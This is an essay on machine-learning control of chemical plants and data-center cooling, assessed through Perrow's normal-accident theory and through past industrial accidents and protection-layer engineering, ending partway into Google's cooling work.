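# Machine-learning control of data-center cooling and chemical plants, judged by Perrow's theory of accidents

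## Perrow's theory of accidents and how an industrial plant is controlled

Most large industrial plants use automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and software compares the readings with target values and opens or closes valves to bring the readings closer to the targets. For decades engineers wrote that software's rules by hand. Machine-learning control replaces some of those rules with a model or policy that a computer fits to plant data or to a simulation. Google has used such software since 2018 to control cooling in data centers, the buildings that house its computers. A chemical plant in Japan has used it since 2022 on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points.

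Machine-learning control has not led to any publicly known disaster in data-center cooling or chemical plants. The possible reasons suggest different lessons for anyone who wants to extend its use. Engineers may have put tight enough limits on what the software can do. Operators can also overrule it, and the older control system can take over when something looks wrong. But companies may have given it only easy jobs, or a few years at a handful of plants may be too short a record to reveal much. Choosing between these explanations requires a theory of how disasters happen in plants and some idea of where in a plant the software sits. The theory used here comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in certain kinds of system, however hard people try to prevent them.

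### Two kinds of accident

Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, traced his interest to 1979, when he was asked for a position paper on that year's accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a course text on Perrow's work, perhaps a cup of water leaked from some seals and probably caused the false signal that stopped two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started as designed, but they pushed against valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier, and a repair tag covered one of the lights that would have shown they were closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the light showed the command sent to the valve and nothing showed its actual position.

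All of this took thirteen seconds. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and made things worse. Over half of the core melted. Perrow wrote in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) that three of the four failures had happened before and that any of the four would have been easy to handle alone.

Perrow defined a system accident, or normal accident, as one in which several failures, often small, interact in a way that nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. In a component failure accident, by contrast, one or more parts fail in a sequence that the designers could foresee. For example, a pump breaks, the tank it feeds runs dry, and production stops. Perrow reserved "accident" for events that damage at least a whole subsystem, and called smaller events, such as a broken valve or a failed steam generator, "incidents".

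Component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. According to Ohio University, Perrow estimated that a tenth of them described accidents and that 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents. That works out to 15 to 30 system accidents a year across the industry. Perrow used "normal" to describe a property of the system, not the frequency of accidents. He compared this to dying, which is normal for people although each person does it only once.

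In 2012 Perrow described a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. Most famous industrial disasters don't meet that definition, and he attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima to bad management. By the same standard, a terrible accident at a plant controlled by learned software would not be evidence for Perrow's theory if the plant's engineers had skipped a known precaution.

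A clean record is also hard to interpret. Critics could ask Perrow why nuclear plants had produced so few catastrophes if accidents were inevitable. He answered by looking at how much of the operating experience came from similar reactors. At the time of Three Mile Island, the industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 came from reactors the size of the one that failed. Anyone who cites the record of learned controllers likewise has to count how many years of it come from similar software doing a similar job.

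### Complexity and coupling

What makes a system prone to such accidents, in Perrow's account, is a combination of two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. Perrow listed eight contrasts between complex and linear systems in *Accidents, Normal*:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Unrelated parts close together | Parts spread out in space |
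| Common-mode connections (one component serves several others) | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple controls that interact | Single-purpose, separate controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

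Proximity is the easiest of these to picture. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999) describes a tanker whose cargo reached the engine room by a path no one had designed. The ship grazed a submerged wreck on the Mississippi, which gashed it where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

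Indirect information matters more to anyone who builds controllers. The same book quotes an engineer at a plant with a reformer, a type of chemical furnace. During start-up, operators lowered the fuel pressure and judged how far to lower it by the temperature of the gas leaving the furnace. Over part of the range, that temperature did not respond because surplus fuel was passing unburned into another section. An operator who watched only the exit temperature could easily misjudge the fuel, and so could a computer program with only that reading.

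Complexity is a matter of degree, and most interactions are linear even in the most accident-prone systems. According to Ohio University, perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in an accident-prone system, compared with 99 percent in others.

Perrow's other property is tight coupling. He took the phrase from mechanics, where it means "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted from his book in *When accidents are normal*). In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method leads to the product. Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. Any buffers and substitutes were planned by a designer in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise. Improvisation is still sometimes possible under tight coupling. At Three Mile Island, the staff used two pumps that had not been designed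 for cooling the core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

In Ohio University's reading, a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly compared with human thinking, even if its parts affect each other strongly. When a complex system fails, operators are unsure what has gone wrong, and if the system is also tightly coupled, they have little time to find out.

The two properties also require opposite ways of organizing a plant. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, lays out the argument in its review of accident theories, *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*. Complex interactions call for decentralized decisions, because the people near the equipment are best able to understand an odd combination of small failures. Tight coupling calls for central control, because the response has to be quick and coordinated. Perrow doubted that any organization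 could do both at once, and he found that risky systems usually erred towards centralization. A program that chooses settings for many pieces of equipment from one overall view of the plant also tends to centralize control.

### The four quadrants

Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a chart, with interactions running from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. Dams and railways are at the upper left, tight but linear. A dam failure may be impossible to stop, but it is easy to understand as it happens. Assembly lines, most manufacturing and the post office are at the lower left. Universities and research firms are at the lower right, where surprising interactions are common but there is plenty of time to deal with them. The upper right contains systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, including nuclear plants,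 aircraft, space missions and chemical plants.

His example for chemical plants was the reuse of waste heat. A plant saves fuel by using heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, usually through a heat exchanger, in which two fluids pass on either side of a metal wall. If the exchanger fails, both stages go wrong together, and the operators see the symptoms of both mixed together. SINTEF adds that such links create feedback loops, in which a disturbance may grow, die away or even reverse. Automatic controls that keep the plant steady can also hide the fault that is disturbing it.

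An assembly line has none of this, since a failure in the middle does not affect the earlier steps. Chemical plants are also tightly coupled because their reactions are almost instantaneous and operators cannot delay or extend them. Perrow wrote that with processes that transform materials, "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why".

Yet Perrow also put "some continuous processing", with drugs and bread as examples, on the linear side of the chart. So knowing that a unit runs a chemical process is not enough to place it. Data centers are not on the chart. An analyst has to place one using the listed characteristics, for instance by checking how fast the computers overheat once cooling stops and how much of the cooling equipment shares pumps, pipes or sensors.

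### Catastrophe and the remedy

A system can be prone to system accidents and still be unable to hurt many people. Perrow therefore assessed catastrophic potential separately. *Accidents, Normal* describes it as the capacity to kill hundreds of people at once or to contaminate large amounts of land and the living things on it. Such an outcome requires a combination of a large volume of toxic or explosive material, a spark or the wrong wind, unwarned people living nearby, and a poor emergency response. If any of these is missing, the accident need not become a catastrophe.

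Perrow argued that society should abandon systems that fail this test badly, scale them back sharply, or redesign them so that their interactions are more linear and their coupling is looser. He thought redesign often worked. For example, the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine it replaced, and separation rules and narrow air lanes loosened the coupling of air traffic. In 2012 he described the same idea in terms of modules, self-contained units whose failures don't spread.

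Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but to tolerate and improve chemical plants. He weighed each technology's catastrophic potential against the cost of doing without it. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* quotes his reasoning that accidents at chemical plants would normally kill hundreds of bystanders, compared with thousands or millions for the nuclear systems.

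Perrow did not see more safeguards as a general answer, because each one adds parts and connections. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium sheet that reviewers had insisted on as a safety device tore loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced common-mode failures to added complexity, some of which engineers had introduced to prevent such failures. In these failures, which engineers usually call common-cause failures, one fault, such as a bad shared sensor, disables several safeguards at once.

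### From the sensor to the relief valve

A closed steel tank is a simple example of how engineers arrange control and protection. Cold liquid flows in, steam running through a coil heats it, and warm liquid flows out. The operators want the liquid at 80°C. If it gets much hotter, it boils and the pressure rises.

At the bottom are a thermometer, which is the sensor, and a valve on the steam line. A feedback loop connects them. The target of 80°C is the setpoint, and the error *e* is the setpoint minus the reading. Nearly every plant uses some version of the PID controller, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms, which sets the valve opening *u* by a short formula:

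u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

If the thermometer reads 76°C and Kp is 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree, the first term contributes 20 points. The second term grows as long as any error remains, which removes the small permanent gap that the first would leave on its own. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and eases the valve back before the temperature overshoots. The formula contains no description of the tank or anything connected to it.

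A real plant may have hundreds of such loops, and its conventional control system runs them all. Engineers call it a distributed control system in process plants and a building management system in buildings. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, says the functions of such systems include monitoring and recording the plant's state, informing the operators, and letting them change it.

Many plants add a layer above this, advanced process control, which coordinates loops that affect one another. Its standard method is model-predictive control. The controller holds a mathematical model of the process and uses it to predict, say, the next hour of temperatures for many possible sequences of steam settings. It picks the sequence with the lowest total cost, for example the sum over all steps of

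(predicted temperature − setpoint)² + λ · (change in steam setting)²

where λ is the penalty on abrupt moves. It rejects any sequence that breaks a constraint, such as a maximum temperature. Then it carries out only the first step, takes new readings and starts again. In most plants the result is a new setpoint, which goes down to the PID loops. This is supervisory control: the upper layer decides what the temperature should be, and the lower one moves the valve.

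If the tank still overheats, an alarm sounds. HSE describes alarm systems as a way to notify an operator that a process is leaving its normal operating range. But they depend on the operator believing them. Perrow observed in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that alarms always outnumber actual accidents, so operators get used to explaining them away.

The next layer, a safety instrumented system, acts without the operator. It has its own thermometer, logic and valve, and it shuts off the steam at perhaps 95°C whatever the control system is doing. Plants also use interlocks, which are fixed rules that block or force an action under a stated condition. For example, an interlock may prevent the steam valve from opening while the tank is empty. The last layer consists of purely mechanical devices, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure or a rupture disk that bursts. ABB's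 *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* adds a dike around the equipment, then emergency response by the plant and the community. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces a similar set of layers from IEC 61511, an international standard for safety instrumented systems.

Chemical Processing's *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety* gives the example of an accident that would happen once a year without protection. Five layers of protection, each cutting the risk by a factor of ten, reduce that to once in 100,000 years. But if engineers put most of those layers inside a single control system, the risk falls only by a factor of 100. Industry standards let a plant claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk for its control system, however modern it is.

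Multiplying the factors is valid only if the layers fail independently, which they do not in common-cause failures. The IEC standard addresses this problem. Its contents list has one clause on counting the control system as a protection layer and another on preventing common-cause failures. Perrow doubted whether designers could ever find all the hidden connections.

### Where learned software enters

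A learned controller chooses setpoints or valve positions using a model or policy fitted to data or simulation. One type uses a learned model, often a neural network, inside model-predictive control. This is not sharply distinct from older practice, since engineers have long fitted the simpler models in conventional predictive controllers to data from plant tests. A neural network can represent more complicated behavior than those models, but it is harder to inspect.

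The other main way is reinforcement learning. Here the program learns a policy, a rule that maps the current readings to an action, by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

in which γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the tank, the reward each minute might be minus the cost of the steam, with a large deduction whenever the temperature strays more than two degrees from 80°C. Trial and error on a live plant is expensive and possibly dangerous, so developers often train the policy on a simulator or on past operating records. The policy is then only as good as those stand-ins for the plant. Predictive control does its searching afresh at every step; a trained policy has done most of it in advance and answers almost at once.

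Either kind can be used in several ways. It can advise an operator, who applies or ignores the advice. In direct control, its output takes effect without a person approving each action. Direct control is still supervisory if the output is a setpoint and the PID loops continue to move the valves. The software can also replace a PID loop and position the valve itself, which removes a layer of control between a bad decision and the steam flow.

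In all of these arrangements, the safety instrumented system and the relief valve can stay as they were. Engineers add protections specifically against the learned controller. Constraints can limit its actions, such as "never open the steam valve beyond 60 percent", which is easy to enforce. They can also limit later readings, such as "never let the tank pass 85°C", but these limits are only as reliable as the controller's predictions of what the tank will do. Fallback returns the plant to the conventional control system when a check fails, and an override lets the operator do the same by hand.

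How well these layers protect the plant depends on what they share. Suppose the tank's thermometer drifts and reads ten degrees low. A learned controller adds steam, as a PID loop would, and a constraint set at 85°C does not trip until the liquid reaches 95°C. The alarm stays silent, and a fallback check that uses the same reading finds nothing wrong. Only the safety instrumented system, which has its own thermometer, can still catch the error before the relief valve opens.

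The operator is a less certain safeguard than the diagram of layers suggests. SINTEF, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1987 work on the ironies of automation, notes that people who no longer run a process by hand lose the experience they need when the automatic control fails. They may not know which mode the system is in. *Normal Accidents* describes how the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* was running at full speed through a channel in the Scilly Isles when he ordered a hard left turn away from the rocks. The ship did not respond because he had forgotten to take the steering off automatic. He switched to manual and helped the helmsman turn the wheel, but it was too late, and the ship lost 100,000 tons of oil.

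## Chemical plants before learned control, 1974 to 2010

Chemical plants had most of the protective layers that now surround reinforcement-learning programs by 2010, before such a program ran a distillation column in Japan. Companies and regulators had added many of these layers after explosions and gas releases. The same accidents show how the layers fail, and so how well they can protect a plant that installs a learned controller.

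### Flixborough and Bhopal

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in the north of England, made the raw material for a type of nylon. One section pumped cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a row of reactors at 155°C and more than eight times atmospheric pressure. In March 1974 staff found reactor No. 5 cracked and leaking. They removed it and joined its neighbors with a temporary 20-inch pipe to keep production going. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Safety under scrutiny* reports that they made the pipe on site without engineering drawings or calculations, and that the acting engineer who approved it was unqualified for his post.

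On Saturday, June 1, 1974, a pipe broke at the Flixborough chemical plant, and a cloud of cyclohexane vapor spread through the plant and exploded. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the official Court of Inquiry's report, counted 28 deaths, including all 18 people in the control room, and 1,821 damaged houses. The works engineer had left early in the year, and nobody had replaced him. No mechanical engineer on the site had enough authority to insist on proper checks.

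The minister told Parliament that the Court had found the pipe inadequately supported between two expansion bellows, which are flexible joints (Hansard, 1975). *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), leaves open whether a fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe caused the break. Either way, a qualified engineer could have foreseen that a badly supported pipe might fail, so Flixborough fits Perrow's description of a component failure accident.

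Flixborough became the standard argument for management of change, the practice of reviewing every modification for hazards before anyone uses it. That makes the accident relevant to control software, even though no controller could have kept the pipe from failing. The BP refinery at Texas City later required such a review for any change to process control. A similar rule would cover installing a learned controller, and presumably each retrained version too.

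In Bhopal, India, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide stored methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid used to make pesticides. It evaporates easily and heats up when it touches water, so plants keep it at or below 0°C. On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a storage tank. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) estimates that more than 40 tons of the chemical escaped into the surrounding neighborhoods and killed close to 3,800 people immediately. *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985) called the leak the worst tragedy in the history of the chemical industry.

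The plant's design included five defenses. Refrigeration would slow a reaction in the tank, and a temperature alarm would reveal it. A scrubber would neutralize escaping gas, a flare would burn it, and a water curtain would react with whatever got past both. A timeline in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (1985) records how the plant lost some of these defenses. It shut down the refrigeration in June, and the liquid then stayed at 15 to 20°C. Someone disconnected the temperature alarm, and nobody reset it for the warmer tank. In October the staff put the scrubber's pump on standby, where only an operator could start it. The flare was out of service because of a corroded pipe. The water curtain had also corroded, and it was not designed for so large a release.

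Union Carbide's own investigation, quoted by a campaign site in *UCC’s Report*, concluded that a colder tank would have "considerably extended the time available for corrective action". In Perrow's terms, turning off the refrigeration tightened the plant's coupling. The five defenses used different equipment, but all depended on the same management to maintain them and keep them switched on.

### One Bhopal, many releases

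Perrow did not count Bhopal as a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes. But the disaster led him to extend his theory, as he explained in *Accidents, Normal*. Hundreds of chemical plants had been capable of a similar disaster for decades, but only Bhopal had one. He concluded that catastrophes are rare for much the same reason as system accidents, because many things have to go wrong together.

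His examples were accidents in which one of those things was missing. A vapor cloud large enough to destroy a Florida suburb drifted over it at night, when no cars were around to ignite it. Flixborough exploded on a Saturday, when few people were at work, and the Court of Inquiry also considered its location among fields fortunate. In 1985 a release from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent about 100 people to the hospital, but the gas was less toxic than Bhopal's and there was less of it. Inspectors had declared that plant very safe shortly before the release, but called it an accident waiting to happen when they returned.

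The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that had Bhopal's catastrophic potential, though none became a catastrophe. The American industry would have looked perfectly safe in those years to anyone who counted only disasters. For learned controllers too, near misses would be much better evidence about their safety than the absence of a disaster.

Bhopal changed the rules more than any other chemical accident. American chemical engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985. In 1990, Congress required a federal process-safety standard and created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate accidents. The standard took effect in 1992 and has 14 mandatory elements, including hazard analysis, written procedures, equipment maintenance and management of change.

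### Misled operators at Milford Haven and Texas City

On July 24, 1994, a disturbance at Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales left a control valve shut while the control system indicated that it was open. A light at Three Mile Island had misled operators about a valve in the same way. The level and flow readings at Milford Haven were also wrong. Liquid hydrocarbons flowed into a distillation column for several hours, but none flowed out of the bottom. Pressure rose, liquid passed into the flare system, and a pipe there failed, releasing a cloud of hydrocarbons that exploded.

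Alarms made the problem harder to diagnose. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists an excessive number of alarms among the causes, along with displays that gave no overview of the process. HSE's leaflet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. In 1999 EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, published guidance that a control room should produce no more than about 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after an upset. HSE recommended an automatic device to stop the feed before a column overfills.

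Eleven years later, BP's refinery at Texas City had no such device. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators restarted a 170-foot distillation column on March 23, 2005, after a month of maintenance. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours while almost none came out. At 1:04 p.m. the control system displayed a level of 7.9 feet, when the true level was 158 feet.

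The false reading came from a displacer, a solid body that hangs in the bottom of the column. The instrument works out the level from how strongly the liquid buoys the displacer up. Once the liquid covers it, more liquid on top makes no difference, but the buoyancy still depends on density. Hot hydrocarbons are lighter than cold ones, so as the column filled and warmed, the reading fell. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that the covered instrument would read 100 percent with a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. At 300°F (149°C), the liquid in the column was only about 0.55 times as dense:

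0.55 ÷ 0.705 = 0.78

The display showed a level of 78 percent, which looked right to the operator at the control board because he expected the level to drop as the column heated up.

Other instruments should have exposed the error. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, probably because its worn parts had jammed. A sight glass, through which workers could have seen the liquid, had been too dirty to use for years. Technicians could not take either of these instruments or the level transmitter out for repair while the unit was running, because the valves that isolate each one from the process leaked. Managers had some of those valves replaced during the shutdown, then restarted the unit before anyone had recalibrated the transmitter or cleaned the glass. Technicians needed a clean sight glass to calibrate the transmitter, so the dirty glass also helped to keep the transmitter's readings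 wrong.

The blowdown drum, which received liquid from the relief valves, also had a high-level alarm. Technicians tested the alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a rod, and it passed. But the float had a hole and had filled with fluid, so rising liquid would not have lifted it properly.

Shortly before 1 p.m. the operators realized that no product was leaving the column, and they opened the outlet valve. The hot liquid flowed out through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The warmer feed heated the column further, and its contents expanded and began to boil. The column overflowed at about 1:14 p.m., although by then it held less material than before. Opening the valve was the correct action, but it helped cause the overflow through the kind of link between stages that Perrow used as his example of complexity in chemical plants.

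The three relief valves opened as designed and sent about 52,000 gallons of liquid to the blowdown drum. The drum was too small, and its stack was open to the air because no owner had ever connected it to a flare. Liquid shot out of the top and formed a vapor cloud, which a pickup truck's engine probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

Despite the surprise in the heat exchanger, Texas City was not a system accident as Perrow defined it. Supervisors started the unit with instruments they knew were faulty. BP had set targets to cut budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and by another 25 percent in 2005. The unit's blowdown stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents. The column also took hours to fill, which in Perrow's terms is a good deal of slack, but the operators could not use that time while the display looked normal.

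The written procedure required the outlet valve to be on automatic, with a setpoint of 50 percent. Even the false level reading stayed far above 50 percent all morning, so this simple control would probably have opened the valve and let the liquid out despite the bad sensor. But the operator had disabled it by closing the valve by hand, partly because he understood that he was not to send product to storage. His intervention is awkward for anyone who counts on human control as the main safeguard.

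Software might also have helped by comparing the column's inflow and outflow. The instruments indicated 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving, and even that outflow reading was false. The operator's screen for outgoing product did not show the inflow. Comparing the two would have shown a large surplus building up in the column.

### Why plants separate control from protection

After the Texas City accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended an independent safety instrumented system wherever overfilling a column could have severe consequences. Such systems follow IEC 61511, an international standard first published in 2003. The standard aims to keep protection separate enough that a failure of the control system does not disable it. Separation also helps because engineers often adjust control software, and each adjustment could damage protective logic running on the same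 machine.

Control and protection also fail differently. A control loop runs constantly, so a fault in it usually disturbs the plant and someone notices. A trip, or automatic shutdown, may sit idle for years, and can be broken the whole time without any sign. Crowl and Louvar (2019) call these revealed and unrevealed failures in their undergraduate textbook, *Chemical Process Safety*. The only way to find an unrevealed failure before an emergency is to test for it.

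A standard approximation gives the average probability that a simple trip will fail when the plant needs it:

p ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of unrevealed failures and T is the time between tests. Suppose a trip breaks silently once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year. Then λ is 0.02 a year and p is 0.01. That figure assumes that the test finds the fault. If technicians only lift the float with a rod, they won't detect a leaking float, and the interval that matters is the float's age. After 20 years, a float with the same failure rate would have about a one-in-three chance of being broken.

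Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to combine such figures and decide how much protection a plant needs. They choose one harmful outcome and one cause, such as a column that overflows because its level control fails. They estimate how often the cause occurs and multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails to prevent the outcome. A layer counts only if it could prevent the outcome by itself, the plant can test or audit it, and it is independent of the cause and of the other layers in the calculation.

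The following example is illustrative and does not describe a real plant. A level-control fault occurs 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. An operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm 1 time in 10. The relief system fails 1 time in 100. Without a trip, the expected frequency is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or 1 in 10,000. If the company's target is 1 in a million, the plant needs another factor of 100, and the engineers specify a trip that fails no more than 1 time in 100. IEC 61511 grades trips by safety integrity level. Level 1 covers failure probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, and level 2 continues from there to 1 in 1,000.

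The calculation changes if the control loop, the alarm and the trip all read the same level sensor and a bad reading from it causes the control fault, because the same reading keeps the alarm from sounding and the trip from acting.

| | Independent layers | One bad level sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Control fault | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Operator does not stop it | 1 in 10 | Certain |
| Trip does not stop it | 1 in 100 | Certain |
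| Relief does not stop it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Harmful outcome | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |

The plant has the same number of layers in both columns, but the risk is a thousand times higher in the second. Even if the shared sensor causes only 1 in 1,000 control faults, those few contribute as much risk as all the others together, and the total doubles. Common-cause failures trouble engineers so much because a rare shared fault can add more risk than frequent faults that the layers handle independently.

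Texas City had no automatic high-level trip, so the third row of the example would not apply there. The 1 in 100 in the last row would also have been too generous, because it is justified only if the relief system sends the material somewhere safe. The relief valves at Texas City opened correctly and kept the column from bursting, but they discharged the liquid into a system that could not hold it.

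In this method a learned controller would normally be part of the control system, so its errors would count as causes. However good the controller is, under IEC 61511 a plant cannot claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. That limit is about 0.09 failures a year, close to the 0.1 in the example. A constraint inside the controller may well prevent trouble, but it does not count as a separate layer if it relies on the same readings and computer.

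Separate protection has drawbacks that partly support Perrow's doubts about adding safeguards. Every trip system adds equipment, and a false trip shuts down a healthy unit that operators then have to restart. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered startup especially hazardous. In a ranking the Board reproduced, the Center for Chemical Process Safety rates passive measures highest, such as keeping less of a dangerous substance on site. Active devices such as shutdown systems come next, and written procedures are rated the least reliable.

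### What automation leaves to the operator

The figure of 1 in 10 for the operator is based on someone who notices the alarm, understands it and knows what to do. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to undermine those abilities. Designers automate work because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

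People are bad at monitoring automatic systems. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Taking over is also difficult, because manual skill fades and an operator who has only been monitoring has no recent feel for what the process is doing. Yet the automatic system is most likely to fail when something unusual happens, so the person who takes over needs more skill than usual.

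Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault. A controller may keep compensating for a leak or a fouled pipe until it has no capacity left, and the operator then takes over a plant that is already in serious trouble. Another of her arguments applies more directly to optimizing software. If a company gives a decision to a computer because the computer weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check whether each decision is right and can at best judge whether the result seems acceptable.

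Her remedies included regular periods of manual control, practice on simulators, and displays designed for takeover. She warned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She also thought that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, might need the greatest investment in training. At Texas City, BP instead cut the central training staff from 28 people to eight and gave operators no simulator for practicing abnormal situations. Texas City illustrates the effects of poor preparation, but it is not evidence that automation caused the loss of skill, because the operators were running the startup largely by hand.

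In the illustrative calculation, if lost skill raises the operator's failure rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, the risk with independent layers rises from 1 in a million a year to 5 in a million. This increase is much smaller than the one caused by the shared sensor. Human override accounts for a small share of the protection in a plant with a good trip and good relief, but a much larger share where those layers are missing.

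### Neural networks in process plants in the 1990s

Learned models were used in controlling process plants more than twenty years before Google's cooling system. Pavilion Technologies of Austin, Texas, sold neural-network software to refineries, chemical plants and other factories during the 1990s. Its controller, Process Perfecter, used a neural network as the model in model-predictive control, while a conventional optimizer still calculated the control adjustments.

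Neural networks were attractive for processes in which the same adjustment has very different effects under different conditions. Polymer plants switch among grades of plastic, and a linear model fitted to one grade may be badly wrong for another. S. Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell reviewed the commercial products in *A Survey of Industrial Model Predictive Control Technology* (2003), using figures that vendors supplied in 1999. The vendors reported more than 4,500 applications of linear predictive control and fewer than 100 of nonlinear predictive control. Some of the nonlinear products used physical equations, so the number with neural networks was even smaller.

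The great weakness of a neural network in this role is extrapolation. It can fit its training data closely and still make absurd predictions for conditions the data don't cover. An optimizer makes the problem worse because it searches for the settings with the best predicted result, and may choose settings that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

Pavilion limited the problem partly by dividing the model in two. According to Qin and Badgwell, a neural network trained on the plant's historical records described only the steady state, that is, where the process would settle for a given set of inputs. A simple linear model, fitted to deliberate tests on the plant, described how it moved from one state to another. The controller first used the network to choose a final steady state. On the way there, it did not consult the network afresh at each point. It interpolated the gain,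 which is the change in output for a unit change in input:

K(u) = Kᵢ + (K_f − Kᵢ) · (u − uᵢ) / (u_f − uᵢ)

Here u is the input, and the subscripts i and f mark its initial and final values. If one more unit of steam raises the temperature by 2 degrees at the initial value and by 6 degrees at the final value, the controller assumes 4 degrees halfway between them. It therefore ignores any extreme gain that the network produces between the two endpoints.

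Pavilion also put bounds on the gains while it trained the network. A network can learn the wrong relationship from historical records because operators and control loops were already reacting to the process. In the heated tank described earlier, the controller cuts the steam whenever something else warms the liquid. Less steam may therefore go with hotter liquid in the records, and a network trained on them may learn that steam cools the tank. An optimizer that used this model would add steam to an overheating tank. Eric Hartman of Pavilion described a remedy in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints* (2000). Engineers specify, for example, that the effect of steam on temperature must be positive and below some maximum, and the network is fitted to the data within those limits.

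Aspen Technology, a competitor, used a different safeguard in its product Aspen Target. The product's model added a neural network's correction to a linear model. While the controller ran, the software calculated a model confidence index, a measure of whether current conditions resembled the training data. When the index indicated that the network was unreliable, the software gradually turned off the correction, leaving only the linear model. This was an early kind of fallback, although to a simpler model rather than to the conventional control system.

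Neither design needed any change to the layers beneath it. Many predictive controllers also had rules for handling failed instruments. Qin and Badgwell describe two leading linear products that switched off at once if a critical measurement failed. If a less important measurement failed, the products kept running for a time using the model's predicted value.

Those rules depend on the software detecting that an instrument has failed. The Texas City transmitter sent a steady signal within its normal range, and the slow decline in its reading matched what an experienced operator expected. A confidence index would probably not have flagged the reading either if its training data had come from startups in which the level really did fall.

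## Google's data centers: from advice to direct control, 2014 to 2018

Process plants in the 1990s used neural networks to help control the production of fuels, chemicals and plastics. Google's engineers later applied the same kind of model to a data-center cooling plant, which handles mostly air and water. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which air carries away. Air handling units, which contain a fan and a water coil, move the heat from the air into water. Cooling towers outside then remove the heat from the water, with help from large refrigeration machines called chillers when the weather is too warm for the towers alone. Operators decide how many towers, pumps and chillers to run, how fast to run them, and how cold to make the water.

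Google moved those decisions towards software in three steps. In 2014, a neural network predicted how efficiently a site would run. In 2016, a larger system recommended settings, which people then applied. By 2018, the software was changing the settings itself.

### Predicting a site's efficiency

Engineers measure a data center's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = energy used by the whole building ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

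In 2014 Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-center team, reported in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* that Google's average PUE had fallen from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, but that progress was slowing. A PUE of 1.12 means that cooling, electrical losses and other overhead add 12 percent to the energy that the computers use. Joe Kava, the company's vice president for data centers, wrote in *Better data centers through machine learning* that Gao's work began as a "20 percent project", Google's term for work employees do outside their official jobs.

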